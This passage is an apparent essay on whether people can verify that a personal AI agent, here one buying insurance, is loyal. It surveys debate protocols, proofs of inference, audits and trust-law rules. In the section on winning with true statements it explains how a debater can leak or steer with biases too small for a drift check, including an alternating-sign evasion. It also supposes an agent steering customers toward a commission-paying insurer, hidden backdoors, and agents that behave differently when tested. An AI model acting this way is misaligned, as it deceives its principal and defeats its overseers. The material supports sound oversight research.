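Buhl and colleagues also ask how many bad actions it would take to cause unacceptable harm. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being bad. The chance of harm is about 0.3 per cent if it takes five bad actions, but 63 per cent if it takes only one. To keep the required number high, they put the agent in a datacentre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps twelve hours and produces something like a research paper, which the company uses only if it survives several debates. The company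 then resets the datacentre so that the agent can't continue a plan from one task to the next. Buhl and colleagues also exclude questions that involve value judgements.

A personal agent can't work like that, because it has to spend money, remember last year's claim and weigh what its principal cares about. In an online comment posted as Marie_DB, Buhl agrees that the low-stakes claim is the weakest part of the sketch, even for the datacentre. In a high-stakes setting, two of the four main claims in the safety case fail. One mistake may be enough for disaster, and developers can no longer rely on retraining to keep the error rate down.

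One response is to hold the debate before the agent acts. Buhl and colleagues suggest something similar, checking candidate actions instead of final ones. The woman could forbid her agent to buy anything until a rival has had a day to object, which would work for insurance but not for calling a plumber to a burst pipe. Debating first would also do little about harm that arrives in small amounts. Christiano warns that even where every decision is low-stakes, things can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand. If an agent overspends by £2 on every purchase, the losses add up, but no single purchase would seem worth a debate.

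### One bit and the choice of remedy

A verdict of disloyalty resembles the quick test on RSA-2048, which shows that the number has factors without revealing them.

Other yes-or-no questions would reveal the factors. If someone could reliably answer "does it have a factor between 2 and $m$?" for any $m$, each answer would halve the range, and about 1,024 answers would pin down the smaller factor. Complexity theorists call this a *search-to-decision reduction*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite it when they note that their framework for yes-or-no questions extends to problems with longer answers. The method works if everyone agrees what counts as a solution and the verifier can get a reliable answer to every question.

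The woman could find a new policy by asking whether one covers floods for less than £500, then whether one does for less than £400, and so on. Repairing the agent is harder. She would have to ask whether some change to its weights, beginning with a given string of digits, would make it serve her. Before anyone could answer, she would have to settle what counts as serving her, and someone would have to know how the altered agent would behave in situations it hasn't met. Those are the interest and disposition questions again. The verdict doesn't narrow the search much either, since an agent that followed the commission needs a different repair from one that misread the flood clause.

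She could also have the debaters argue over the remedy. In an example from Irving and colleagues, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the judge can rank any two destinations, perfect play leads to the best one, because any worse proposal loses to it. Similarly, one debater might tell the woman to cancel the policy and the other might tell her to change agents. She wouldn't have to think of the remedies herself, but she would have to compare their consequences, which neither debater could show her on a page because they haven't happened yet.

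### Who can change the agent?

The verifier may also choose a remedy that she can't carry out, because only the supplier can retrain the agent or rewrite its standing instructions. Her verdict concerns the version that took part in the debate, and the supplier may replace that version next week. The update could remove the fault, or a later one could bring it back, and she might not hear about either. Buhl and colleagues suggest regular outside checks that the company is following its own procedure, even though the company in their setting wants to find the agent's faults.

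She can leave, but suppose that moving her records, teaching a new agent her preferences and reviewing the old one's purchases would cost her £300 in time and fees. If she looks one year ahead, she is better off staying with an agent that costs her £299 a year, even after a debate has made her certain of that loss. A supplier that knows this can take almost £300 a year from her, and more reliable verdicts won't prevent it.

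### Convincing somebody else

An interactive proof convinces the verifier because she drew the random numbers herself and knows the prover couldn't have predicted them. If she takes her case to a court or a regulator, the people who read the transcript don't know that, so it may not convince them.

The sumcheck example shows how easy a forgery can be. A prover that knew the first draw would be 5 could get the false count of four accepted by sending $7X + 4$. A forger always knows the draws, because he writes both sides of the conversation. He can pick 5 and 3 first and then fit the prover's lines to them. Every check passes, and the transcript doesn't show that he chose the draws first. A court could run the protocol again with its own random numbers, but only if the prover took part.

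In 1986 the cryptographers Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced the *Fiat–Shamir transform*, which replaces the verifier's coins with a *hash function*. A hash function turns any text into a number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The prover computes each draw as the hash of everything written so far. It can no longer choose a polynomial to suit a draw it already knows, because changing the polynomial changes the draw. Anyone can recompute the hashes years later, so the conversation becomes a written proof that a court can check alone.

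This weakens the guarantee, because a dishonest prover can privately try false polynomials until one gives a convenient hash. About half a dozen attempts would be enough with the numbers 0 to 10, but with numbers of realistic size the search would take more computation than anyone has. Even so, soundness no longer covers a prover with unlimited computing power, and it depends on the hash function behaving as if it were random.

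The transform also replaces only random draws. A hash cannot replace the woman's opinion of an exclusion or show that two provers were in separate rooms. A debate transcript's weight as evidence also depends on whether the losing side was trying to win, and a court cannot rule out that the woman and a friendly competitor wrote both parts. Digital signatures would at least show which statements came from the agent, and if the debate ended at a clause in the policy, the court can read the clause.

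The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore have names for this difference in their work on incomplete contracts. They call a fact *observable* if the parties can see it, and *verifiable* if they can also establish it before an outsider such as a court. Courts can enforce only terms that depend on verifiable facts. The vocabulary is confusing here, because the verifier in an interactive proof may learn a fact that is observable but not verifiable in the economists' sense. If the supplier had promised the woman £500 in the event of disloyalty, a debate might leave her certain that the supplier owes her the money but still unable to collect it.

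She and the supplier could agree in advance that an arbitrator will judge any debate and make any random draws. The arbitrator would then be the verifier and would need everything a verifier needs. For some narrow claims, the supplier could instead publish a proof that anyone can check.

### Winning with true statements

By the end of a debate, the woman has also read the arguments, and they may affect what she does next even if her verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study this possibility. They distinguish an agent's *task objective*, which in a debate is to win, from a *latent objective*, which is anything else it pursues through the conversation. Writing $\Phi$ for success at the task, $\Psi$ for success at the latent objective and $\lambda$ for the importance of the latter, the agent maximises the expected value of

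$$\Phi + \lambda\Psi$$

among the strategies that still win often enough. If only one strategy could win, $\lambda$ would make no difference, but usually there are many.

Their example is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who wants people to blame neglected maintenance can prove the bridge unsafe with evidence that points to maintenance. The woman's debate could similarly be about whether her present policy is inadequate. The policy is inadequate because it excludes both floods and subsidence, and either exclusion would be enough to win the argument. If the insurer that pays the agent's commission is known for its flood cover, the agent can talk about floods. The woman then reaches the right verdict from true statements and goes looking for flood cover. Unlike Collman's judge, who ruled on something other than the question, she has answered the question correctly.

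To find out how much freedom a winning debater has, Holland and colleagues analyse the version of doubly-efficient debate for judges whose answers vary, in which prover A states a probability at every step. Let $Q$ be a hidden fact with the value $+1$ or $-1$. The agent works out each probability honestly and then adds $\Delta Q$ to it. Its opponent has to tolerate small discrepancies, since both sides are only estimating. Let $K$ be the program's sensitivity to such errors, as before, and let $d$ be $150K$, rounded up. Holland and colleagues prove that if

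$$\Delta < \frac{1}{16d},$$

the agent wins almost exactly as often as the program itself would say yes, to within about 1.3 percentage points. For $K = 1$, the limit on $\Delta$ is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 of a percentage point. Beyond this range, a large enough bias leads an honest opponent to object and the agent to lose.

Such a small bias reveals almost nothing in one step, but the information accumulates. Over $T$ steps, what the transcript reveals about $Q$ grows at least in proportion to

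$$\Delta^2 T,$$

up to a fixed share of all there is to know. (One passage in the paper has $\Delta T$, but the theorem and its proof have $\Delta^2 T$.) The square appears for the same reason that it takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ tosses to tell a coin that lands heads 50.04 per cent of the time from one that does so 49.96 per cent of the time. For $\Delta = 1/2{,}400$, that is nearly six million steps. The result also assumes that every step has a probability between 1 and 99 per cent, because steps with obvious answers leave little room for bias.

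The theorem measures how much information the transcript contains, but it doesn't establish that anyone would notice that information or act on it. The woman won't read six million steps, although a program designed to find the information could. The bridge and the flood clause are closer to how an agent might steer a person, but they are illustrations, and the experiments with human judges measured the judges' accuracy and confidence, not what they did afterwards. Holland and colleagues do prove that a debater still has some choice about what else to convey when the verdict is correct and the statements are nearly accurate.

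As a partial remedy, they let the opponent object to a drift as well as to a single step. The verifier then re-estimates the last $W$ probabilities and averages the differences, keeping their signs. Honest errors tend to cancel in the average, but a constant bias doesn't, so the check can catch a bias of about

$$\frac{1}{d\sqrt{W}}.$$

With this rule, an honest agent with a true claim still wins at least 60 per cent of the time, while one whose bias is at least that large wins at most once in 150 debates.

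To catch a bias of 1/2,400 when $K = 1$, the check needs a window of 256 steps. With the published constants, settling the whole window takes about 11 billion answers, compared with 20 million for a single step. The agent can also switch to a smaller bias. In a longer debate, the window has to grow in proportion to the debate's length to keep the total leak equally small, so the amount of work is no longer fixed, as it was in the original protocol.

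An agent could also avoid the check by adding $\Delta$ at odd steps and subtracting it at even steps when $Q$ is $+1$, and doing the reverse when $Q$ is $-1$. The differences cancel in the average, but anyone who knows the pattern can still recover $Q$. Holland and colleagues state that their guarantee limits the strategy they studied and doesn't make transcripts confidential.

Retraining the agent doesn't remove this freedom either, because a reward for correct answers treats all correct answers alike. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their debates might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading. *Unexploitable search*, a proposal from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, tries to address the problem with another game. Bob secretly chooses a category, such as "recommends the insurer that pays the commission". Alice then gives her answer. She loses if it falls into the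 category and Bob can produce a similar answer outside it that scores as well. Since she doesn't know the category, her best strategy is to spread her choices over all the good answers.

The proposal's modest first goal is to make harmful answers no more than half of the total, assuming that every harmful answer has a harmless one of similar quality close by. In the comments on the post, a critic doubted that the method could ever reduce that share from half to nearly zero. The reply was that it may be enough to stop an AI system from pursuing the same hidden aim across many answers.

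### Leaving, publishing and suing

A principal who can't retrain her agent still has some power over the supplier. She can leave without having to prove anything to anyone, warn other customers, or sue over whatever a court can check.

Her departure alone matters little to a large supplier, but if enough customers leave, the supplier's most profitable choice can change. Suppose the supplier earns £100 a year from each customer, plus a £30 commission if the agent favours one insurer. Taking the commission is profitable only if fewer than about 23 per cent of customers leave because of it. If a quarter of them believed a published verdict and left, the supplier would earn more by refusing the commission. It might then train the agent on its customers' verdicts, which would return debate to its intended use, although the supplier would still decide which verdicts to count. Readers of a published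 verdict also face the same difficulty as the court, since a competitor could have invented the debate.

Pooling customers' records can reveal a bias that no single debate would expose. Suppose five insurers suit most customers equally well, and the agent recommends the one that pays it commission to 30 per cent of those customers rather than 20. It could defend each recommendation with true statements and win. But an agent that chose evenly among the five would recommend that insurer to about 200 customers in 1,000, give or take 13, and would almost never reach 300 by chance. A court could recount the recommendations itself. The comparison depends on the customers having similar needs, and on someone collecting all 1,000 records, which the supplier already has but no single customer does.

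## Which questions about loyalty do meet the premises?

A court can recount those recommendations because the question has a fixed meaning and the records contain everything needed to answer it. A few other narrow questions also meet both conditions. None of them covers the whole question of loyalty, but some come close to covering one part of it.

### Is this the model that the auditor tested?

Even if an auditor examines the agent and finds nothing wrong, the supplier could still answer the woman with a cheaper model, or with one biased toward a particular insurer. A program could determine whether a given model produced a given reply by running the model on the request and comparing the outputs. The woman can't run this program because she doesn't have the weights, so the supplier has to prove the result to her.

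The supplier first publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint of the weights. It can make one by cutting the weights into blocks, hashing each block, and repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one number remains. Nobody can feasibly find different weights with the same fingerprint, so the auditor can identify the model it tested by quoting that number. With each reply, the supplier sends a *proof of inference*, which shows that weights with this fingerprint turn the woman's request into this reply.

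Language models spend most of their computation on long sums of products, which suits the sumcheck protocol. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) applies sumcheck to whole models, using arithmetic modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion. Modulo 11, the numbers 4 and 15 are the same, so a prover could substitute one for the other and still pass. The same problem arises with the larger prime, so the system needs extra checks to keep every quantity below it.

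Rounding causes more trouble. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the second 0.4, and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Ordinary models round like this billions of times, in an order that depends on the hardware and on how many other customers the server is handling. Solberg therefore defines a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and the supplier has to serve that version. For one model with 32 billion parameters, the whole-number version picks the same next word or word fragment (a *token*) as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. An audit of the original therefore doesn't automatically apply to the whole-number version, which is the one the supplier can prove things about.

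The best-known system of this kind is FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it works on a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve would take about nine seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a model with only 7 billion parameters.

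| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 7 billion parameters | 400 billion | 32 billion |
| Time to prove | 388 seconds for one run | about 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Size of a proof | 183 kB | 18.8 MB | 135 MiB |
| Time to check it | 2.4 seconds | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | yes | yes, but not the architecture | no |

Proofs are still slow to produce. FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its own whole-number version. FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, which is shorter than many insurance policies. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a much faster method, in which the supplier commits to the model's internal activity and reveals part of it. The verifier needs only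 12 milliseconds, but the method relies on an assumption about how well that activity distinguishes one computation from another, whereas the others rely on cryptography.

Proofs also differ in what they cover. By default FlashProve checks a single token, the one the model ranks highest. Solberg points out that FlashProve accepts a reply that someone has cut short. "This policy covers floods unless the river is within 200 metres" would pass if cut off after "floods". Sable also proves that the model stopped where it should have. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from the ordinary version of FlashProve's model matched the whole-number version at every position. A reply may therefore fail the check only because the supplier used ordinary arithmetic.

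Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to avoid this by leaving the ordinary model unchanged and checking random pieces of its computation, allowing for rounding. These spot checks resemble the ones for robust computations, and they reliably catch a bad reply only if the share of bad work in it reaches a chosen threshold. With the threshold at one half, Song uses 105 checks in each of three groups. The number is high because the supplier could retry privately until the random checks miss the bad work, and the design allows for $2^{64}$ attempts. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes 2,073 checks in total. Song has run the main protocol on models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, so this system is at an earlier stage than the others.

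Song acknowledges that below the threshold the supplier can cheat without risk. At the default setting, it could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply. The design is meant to catch suppliers that save money by running a worse model, because that changes most of the computation. A supplier that wants to steer the woman can run the right model and then change one word, the insurer's name. Song says the system doesn't protect against this kind of small tampering. A proof that covers every token is much more useful to her.

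Even a perfect proof of inference only identifies the model that produced the reply. If the audit missed a backdoor in that model, the proof will still be valid. The auditor also has to examine the supplier's standing instructions, which Song's design includes in the commitment. In similar work on proofs of training, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge on models of up to 13 billion parameters.

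### Do the records obey a stated rule?

Suppose the supplier requires the agent to disclose any commission before it buys something. If a program can recognise a disclosure, it can read every record, so there is no need to sample. Sampling is useful when a person has to read the records, for instance to decide whether a disclosure was clear enough.

The reader draws records at random and checks each one. No study reports the figures below, which are simple arithmetic.

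| Share of records that break the rule | Chance that 300 random checks miss all of them | Checks needed to find one 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | about 300,000 |

A clean sample of 300 records is good evidence that fewer than 1 per cent of all the records break the rule, but almost no evidence that all of them obey it. If a supplier has a million customers with 100 records each, and one record in 100,000 breaks the rule, there are a thousand violations. That may be tolerable if each is a late notice about a £2 charge, but not if each is a house without flood cover.

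The reader can do better by drawing the important records more often, as Song does with the pieces of a computation that require more work. Suppose the woman's agent made 500 purchases this year. A mistake about the house insurance could cost her £180,000, and a mistake about any of the others at most £50. If she draws two purchases at random, she misses the insurance 99.6 per cent of the time. If the chance of drawing a purchase is proportional to what it could cost her, she misses it only about 1.5 per cent of the time. But she will seldom look at the small purchases, so a steady overcharge of £2 could go unnoticed.

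These percentages are meaningful only if two conditions hold. First, the supplier must commit to the log before it learns which records she will draw, for the same reason that the prover in sumcheck must send its polynomial first. It can do this by publishing a fingerprint of the log every night. Second, the log must be complete, because a sample can't include a purchase that the agent never recorded. She can test this by picking random payments from her bank statement and looking for each one in the log. But commissions don't appear on her statement, so to check those she would need the insurers' books.

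### How does the agent do on cases of a known kind?

An auditor can check how often the agent chooses an acceptable policy for customers like last year's, but has no feasible way to check whether it will be loyal in every situation. The first question has a fixed set of cases that someone can draw from. Without a prover, the auditor can have people judge the agent's choice in about 740 randomly drawn cases, and the share of bad choices in the sample will be within five percentage points of the true share at least 95 per cent of the time.

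A prover becomes useful when the supplier also claims that hardly any agent could do better. Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff study such claims in their work on interactive proofs for learning. Let $D$ be the distribution of cases, $L_D(h)$ the share of them that a decision rule $h$ gets wrong, and $H$ the set of rules that the supplier could have used. The claim is that

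$$L_D(h) \;\le\; \min_{h' \in H} L_D(h') + \varepsilon.$$

An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier to accept a rule that satisfies this, and no prover may get a worse rule accepted, except with small probability. The verifier could instead learn the best rule itself, so a proof is worthwhile only if checking it takes less data, or data that is easier to get. Checking takes far less data than learning for some sets of rules, but nearly as much for others, and then the prover is little help. In one protocol, the prover can ask for the right answer to any case it chooses while the verifier sees only random cases, which is roughly the position of a supplier and an auditor.

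The verifier must have its own correctly labelled cases, drawn from the same distribution as the cases it has to judge. If the supplier provides the cases, it can leave out unfavourable ones. For insurance choices, people have to provide the labels, so any mistake they share becomes part of the standard. An agent that recognises test cases can also behave differently in them.

The guarantee is an average over $D$. Suppose 1 per cent of customers live beside a river, and the agent gives all of them a policy without flood cover but gives everyone else a good one. The agent is then right 99 per cent of the time, but that average is no use to the woman if she lives beside a river.

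*Self-proving models*, which Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Rothblum proposed, give a guarantee for each answer. The model gives an answer $y$ to a question $x$ and then has to convince a fixed verifier $V$ that the answer is right. The two halves of the guarantee have different scope:

$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts a wrong } y] \le s \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and every prover},$$

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[V \text{ accepts the model's answer}] \ge \alpha \quad \text{on average over } x.$$

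Their example is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. When asked about 84 and 60, the model answers 12 and adds that $3 \cdot 84 - 4 \cdot 60 = 12$. The verifier checks that 12 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 60 must also divide $3 \cdot 84 - 4 \cdot 60$, so no common divisor can be larger than 12. A model that hasn't learned to find such equations will fail to convince the verifier, but it can't make the verifier accept a wrong answer.

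If an ordinary model is right 95 per cent of the time, its users don't know which answers are wrong. If a self-proving model convinces its verifier 95 per cent of the time, the other 5 per cent of users see a rejection and can look elsewhere, which would suit the woman better. But somebody has to write $V$ first, and Chen and colleagues point out that the work on self-proving models deals with computations that already have interactive proofs. It would be easy to prove "This is the cheapest of these 40 policies that covers floods and pays at least £180,000", but the woman would have to turn "This policy is good for you" into conditions like those before it was easy to prove.

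Hammond and Adam-Day try to avoid hand-writing a verifier by training one on labelled examples. A verifier trained to be right on average usually decides correctly, but a prover may still be able to fool it with particular wrong answers. They would prefer to minimise the worst-case error, but in training they can measure it only over the examples they have. A learned verifier therefore doesn't come with a guarantee of soundness for every input, although a hand-written one can.

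### A ban on commissions

The supplier could promise to obey a rule that makes disloyalty less likely and is easier to check, rather than prove that the agent is loyal. Courts have held trustees to such rules for three centuries. In the English case *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, and the trustee took it for himself. The Lord Chancellor made him give up the lease and the profits, although nobody had shown that he acted dishonestly. If trustees could keep such leases, they would have little reason to press a landlord to renew for the child, and a court can't tell how hard a trustee pressed.

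American trust law goes further with its *no-further-inquiry rule*. If a trustee has a personal interest in a transaction, the beneficiary can have a court undo it, and the court won't ask whether the price was fair. There are exceptions, such as when the beneficiary agreed in advance. Under a rule like this, the court only has to know whether the trustee stood to gain, which documents usually show. It doesn't have to know the trustee's motives.

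For the woman's agent, a similar rule might bar the supplier and any company it controls from receiving anything of value from an insurer whose policies the agent can buy. An accountant with access to both companies' books could check this, so nobody would need to run the agent a thousand times with different commissions to find out whether they influence it.

A strict rule also prevents good deals. If the best insurer insists on paying commission to everyone who sells its policies, the agent can't buy from it. The woman might pay £450 for a policy when an equally good one costs £400. The legal scholar John Langbein argued in 2005 that American courts should let trustees defend a conflicted transaction by proving it was in the beneficiary's best interest. One of his reasons was that modern records and court procedure make the facts much easier to establish than they were when judges created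 the rule. By that reasoning, better methods of checking AI agents would justify looser rules for them, and the poor results of current audits are a reason to keep the rules strict.

The rule misses any disloyalty that doesn't involve a payment it covers, such as a bias the agent picked up from one company's marketing. The supplier may sell its own insurance, or trade recommendations for customer data, which is valuable but easy to leave out of the accounts. An employee may have taken a bribe to plant a backdoor. The proof's soundness guarantee therefore covers only whether the supplier obeyed the rule. How strong the proof is as evidence of loyalty depends on how often disloyal agents are disloyal because of a commission, which no proof system can establish.

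### Can the supplier prove it without giving away its secrets?

Suppliers guard their weights because competitors could copy them, but this needn't stop them from proving claims. A proof is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. FlashProve hides the weights in this sense, although Infobae reports that the time taken to make a proof might still leak information about them. Sable doesn't hide them, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights completely. A supplier with a million customers could produce that many proofs in a day.

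Zero-knowledge proofs also exist for some audits, as long as a program can decide the question. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, mention systems that check computations over private models and training data, and one that certifies the fairness of decisions. They prove that no method works for every check that also needs an oracle, such as a person's judgement, even if the verifier does as much work as the original computation.

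Suppose the supplier claims to have secret standing instructions that a panel of customers would find fair in each of $m$ situations. A table can represent the panel's judgements, with a row for every possible set of instructions, a column for every situation, and a 0 wherever the panel has no objection. The secret is the label of a row of zeros. In the theorem, the entries are random bits and there are $2^m$ rows, so about 37 per cent of such tables have no row of zeros when $m$ is large.

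Suppose the table is one of those, so the claim is false. A dishonest supplier picks a row at random, pretends that it contains only zeros, and follows the honest prover's instructions as if this were true. If the row really did contain only zeros, the supplier's messages would be the same, and so would the panel's answers about every other row. A verifier that never asks the panel about the chosen row must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases, although it should reject the claim in the first and accept it in the second. So a reliable verifier has to ask about that row. To ask whether certain instructions are fair, the verifier has to know them, so they are no longer secret.

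Adding a second debater doesn't protect the supplier's secrets, though it reduces the number of questions the judge has to ask. If both debaters know a secret, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only the supplier's agent knows it, the rival and the judge together are in the position of the single verifier, and the same argument applies.

The theorem rules out only a general method, and it uses an oracle whose answers have no pattern, so some particular questions about human judgement may still have private proofs. Chiesa and colleagues also offer a way around the theorem, which is to have people sign their judgements.

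1. The supplier shows the panel whatever it has to judge. The panel returns each answer with a digital signature on the question and the answer together.
2. The supplier keeps the signed answers secret and runs the agreed program on them.
3. It then gives the verifier a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a set of answers with valid signatures, and that the program ends in yes when it uses them.

The verifier doesn't have to question the panel, so it doesn't need to know the questions. The proof is also quick to check and requires neither an honest rival nor a computation that tolerates wrong answers. Chiesa and colleagues therefore present signatures as another route to scalable oversight, alongside debate and the robust protocols.

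The verifier has to trust the panel to sign only its real answers and to keep its key safe. The supplier has to trust it too, because the panel sees the questions. How much the supplier exposes depends on what the panel judges. A panel that judges the standing instructions has to read them, while one that judges the agent's replies to 1,000 test requests sees the replies but not the weights. In the second case, the supplier could prove to the woman that the weights behind its published fingerprint produced those replies and that the panel approved all of them, without showing her the weights or the replies.

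The panel still has to give and sign every judgement that the program uses, whereas debate needs a person only for the disputed step. At five minutes each, 1,000 judgements take about 83 hours. That is practical for a supplier to do once for a million customers, but it would have to repeat the work for each new version of the agent. The signature also shows only who gave an answer, so if the panel believes a misleading advertisement, it will sign a wrong answer.

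### The insurance policy, one method at a time

Suppose the woman's agent bought her a policy without flood cover from the insurer that pays the commission, and the supplier is willing to use all of these methods.

She first asks whether the audited model chose the policy. The agent read 40 policies of about 10,000 tokens each. If it could read them in 98 pieces of 4,096 tokens, the proofs would cost a little over six dollars at Solberg's figure of 6.4 US cents per piece. One GPU would take about two and a half hours to produce the proofs, her computer would take about half an hour to check them, and they would fill about 14 gigabytes. The proofs pass, so the supplier didn't swap the model. Either the audit missed something or the model had an innocent reason for its choice.

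Next, a program searches the log for a disclosure of the commission and finds one on page 30 of an attachment. The rule required disclosure but didn't specify where, so the program reports that the agent obeyed it. The woman disagrees, and next year she can ask for a rule that requires disclosure in the first paragraph.

The auditor's figures show that the agent chose an acceptable policy for last year's customers 99 per cent of the time. The customer lives beside a river, and the figures don't include a separate rate for people who do.

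She then writes down three conditions. The policy must cover floods, pay at least £180,000, and be the cheapest on the list that does both. A self-proving agent would have to convince a verifier that its choice meets all three, and it can't, because the policy it chose excludes floods. This is the first method to show that something is wrong with the purchase, and it works because she has said what she wants. It doesn't show whether the agent chose the policy for the commission or misread the clause.

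If the supplier had promised to take no commissions, the reason wouldn't matter. The payment in its accounts would break the promise, and she could complain about the payment alone.

Finally, the supplier proves that a panel approved the agent's replies to 1,000 test requests. Like the auditor's figures, this is evidence about the requests in the test. If none of them involved a house beside a river, it adds nothing to her case.

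The table compares the four parts of the loyalty question with the theorems' premises, assuming she uses the best of these methods for each part.

| Premise | Record | Choice | Disposition | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question is fixed | Holds, once someone has worded the rule | In part: whether the policy meets her conditions, but not the motive | In part: for a stated set of cases, but not for every situation | Fails: people disagree about what the question means |
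| The verifier has the whole input | In part: only if the log is complete | In part: she has the policies, but not the agent's reasons | In part: she can have a fingerprint of the weights, but not the future cases | In part: she knows her wishes, but not what she would want on reflection |
| The verifier makes no mistakes | Holds where a program does the checking | In part: people judge the clauses and may share a bias | In part: people label the test cases | Fails: there is no agreed standard for a mistake |
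| Something keeps the prover honest | Holds, if the supplier fixes the log before the random draws | In part: a willing rival can point to a better policy | In part: tests find frequent failures, but not rare or planted ones | Fails: a rival can argue, but has no false step to expose |
| A verdict is enough | In part: it can support a claim for compensation | In part: she can replace the policy, but not repair the agent | In part: she can refuse an agent, but not retrain it | Fails: she has to decide what she wants |

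She can move a question out of the last column by deciding it herself, as she did when she wrote down the three conditions. The agent then has to satisfy only those conditions, so if she forgot to mention subsidence, a policy that excludes it will pass.
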